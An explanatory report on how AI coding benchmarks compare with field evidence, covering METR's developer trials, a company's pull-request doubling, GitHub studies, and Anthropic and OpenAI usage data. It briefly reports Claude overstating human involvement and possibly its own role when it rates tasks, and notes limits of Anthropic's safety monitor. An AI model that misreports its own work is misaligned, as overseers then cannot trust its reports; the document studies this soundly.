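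AI slowed the developers down, although they had expected it to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had. The table shows what the results mean for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The measured 19% slowdown had a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so its size was quite uncertain. But the developers' estimate was well outside that range, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

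The slowdown is consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon, because an agent can be capable of a task and still take up more of an expert's time than it saves. Unlike the newcomers METR timed for its horizons, the developers in the trial knew their code well and could probably have done many of the tasks quickly themselves.

The models in this trial are now far behind the best available, so the slowdown says little about current tools.

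### The 2026 follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

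METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI.

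Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. The real bias was smaller, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

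The first trial had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He also preferred to submit well-defined tasks, and thought AI might have saved more time on the large, open-ended ones he left out.

In the later trial, some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is consistent with a speedup but doesn't prove one, since developers in the first trial had also believed that AI was saving them time.

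### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

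AI wasn't responsible for all of this, because the total also includes the effects of company-wide changes. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with colleagues' output in the same months. They estimated that AI use had increased output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Other statistical methods gave smaller average effects, and one result was not significantly different from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate gains that grow with use.

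The extra work seems real, not just an appearance created by the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as "essentially flat", though the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. AI-written pull requests merged about as often as others by the same developers in the same months. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, called *reverts*, fell slightly, but reverts per developer rose because developers opened more pull requests. If quality per change stayed the same, doubling the number of changes would roughly double the number of bad ones.

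Meanwhile, people checked less of the code. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company increasingly relied on AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the standard for merging may have dropped. The revert rate is better evidence. If the agents' code had become much worse while people were checking less of it, more bad changes should have been merged and later reverted, but the revert rate didn't rise. Still, reverts don't capture bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change later. Bug-fix pull requests also grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from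 AI-written code.

This company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, since it had no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older code is consistent with METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects.

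Other organisations also tend to review AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few prolific users probably account for much of it.

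### More code but few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

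The gains were much smaller at later stages. The figures for lines of code and pull requests below come from LeadDev, and those for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan, where Demirer works.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | up to 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

LeadDev reports a 20% increase in releases rather than 30%, but both figures are far below the increase in coding. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

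Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing it, and these limit the final output. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula with this elasticity, and equal weight on each, gives a sense of how strong the limit is:

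$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the work AI does, $H$ is the work people do, and all three start at 1. If $A$ rises by 180% to 2.8 and $H$ doesn't change, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by just 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the example shows how a large increase in coding can produce a small increase in releases.

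The two studies mostly measure different things, so their results of twice the output and 30% more output don't necessarily conflict. He and colleagues counted pull requests, not releases. They estimate that AI raised pull requests by 46%, which is less than the 65% Demirer and colleagues found. The company in He's study might also have had a much smaller increase in finished features, but nobody counted those.

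The company also had favourable conditions and let many changes through without human review, which removed a limit that other projects still had. The number of releases may understate progress, because a release can contain more improvements than before, but that wouldn't explain why people didn't use the new apps more.

Human code review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. GDPval's estimate of review costs implied a similar limit in other professional work. But the gains from coding agents could still be large. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than twice as much research output per researcher if the code is as good and as concise as before.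 Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### How long people let agents run

A company's output doesn't show how much people had to steer its agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at this steering in records from Claude Code. It divides sessions into *turns*, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

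The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic argues that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because these turns are much shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours. But that gap is weak evidence, because the horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and an agent might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the numbers aren't directly comparable.

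New users let Claude take all its actions without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it about 750 times do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action have little need to interrupt, while those who let Claude work without approval interrupt when it goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks.

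Experienced users' 9% interruption rate isn't an error rate, because only 32% of interruptions in Anthropic's sample were to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. In other cases, Claude was too slow, for example, or the user already had enough help. If the same share applies to experienced users, they interrupt for corrections or missing information in about 3% of turns. That figure leaves out mistakes they noticed only after Claude had finished, and those they never noticed. A long task can also take many turns, so the chance of needing a correction somewhere in it would be much higher.

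The records also show agents stopping to ask for clarification, which most benchmarks don't allow. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

One result comes close to showing that benchmark scores predict real performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released models with better benchmark scores during those months, so scores and real performance improved together. But the staff also had time to learn how to use the tool, and the ratings of task difficulty and success came from Claude itself.

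Claude also classified the actions in Anthropic's wider customer data, where 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so most use so far has been in situations where people can correct mistakes. The data can't show how agents would perform where mistakes can't be corrected.

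### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how its researchers use coding agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI counts a task as a success even when the agent needed help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For October, OpenAI estimated a success rate of about 35% on tasks of this length. If more than half of those successes also needed help, the success rate without help would be below 18%. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different months.

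Another AI agent judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The remaining tasks are probably more like benchmark tasks than the rest of a researcher's work is, so success may be less common overall. An intervention can also be a small hint or a change of mind by the researcher, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without the intervention.

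Anthropic published a different measure later that month. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

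Claude also produced these ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as Slack messages and organised them into 542 categories. Claude then researched how people did the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. A model may overstate its own role, and the separate model could easily share that bias. Anthropic has disclosed the method, but outsiders can't check the ratings without access to the records.

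Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures how people divide up the work, not how often Claude gets it right. The rapid rise may also exaggerate the change. If much of the work was just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised a large share of it to that level.

Anthropic's staff were more cautious in an earlier survey. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of it, according to Anthropic. Such surveys have problems, however. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

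In August, an automated safety monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 actions by the company's agents. That rate doesn't measure how often the agents do their work correctly, because the monitor looks for dangerous actions and would usually let a wrong analysis or a faulty test through.

### How benchmark results compare with these records

Benchmarks and real use agree most clearly that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index report found that Claude's success rate falls as the time a person would need for a task increases, as it does on METR's tests. OpenAI's research tasks show the same pattern. These results support the general shape of METR's curve, at least for the kinds of work people give to Claude and Codex. They don't confirm any particular time horizon, because people choose the tasks and help with them.

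The records also support the benchmarks' evidence that finished work often needs a person's attention, though how much varies between them. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, while the company in He's study merged 85% of its pull requests when AI was writing about 90% of them. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the company's developers could improve an agent's work before submitting it, they had newer models, and their reviewers may have been less strict. The comparison suggests that a benchmark allowing only one attempt can understate how much useful work an agent and a person produce together.

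Benchmark gains do not translate directly into time saved or products shipped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do many short programming tasks, yet experienced developers worked more slowly when they used it. By 2026, agents were writing several times more code, but the number of releases had risen by only about 30%.

None of these studies can test whether an agent would repeat a success, because nobody gives an agent the same real task eight times and compares the results. They also can't show how agents would perform unsupervised. Even at the company in He's study, people reviewed about two thirds of the pull requests, and developers chose which tasks to give the agents. Rare, serious failures are also hard to study in ordinary productivity data, where a deleted database might appear as a single revert or not at all.

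There is also very little evidence about whether benchmarks rank agents correctly for real work. The records in He et al. cover the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but don't show which model each developer used. When the researchers tested for a jump in output after each release, they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025. Output was rising throughout the period, and they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from people using them more. So a company choosing between two agents a few points apart on a benchmark has no good reason, from these studies, to expect the higher-scoring one to need less correction.
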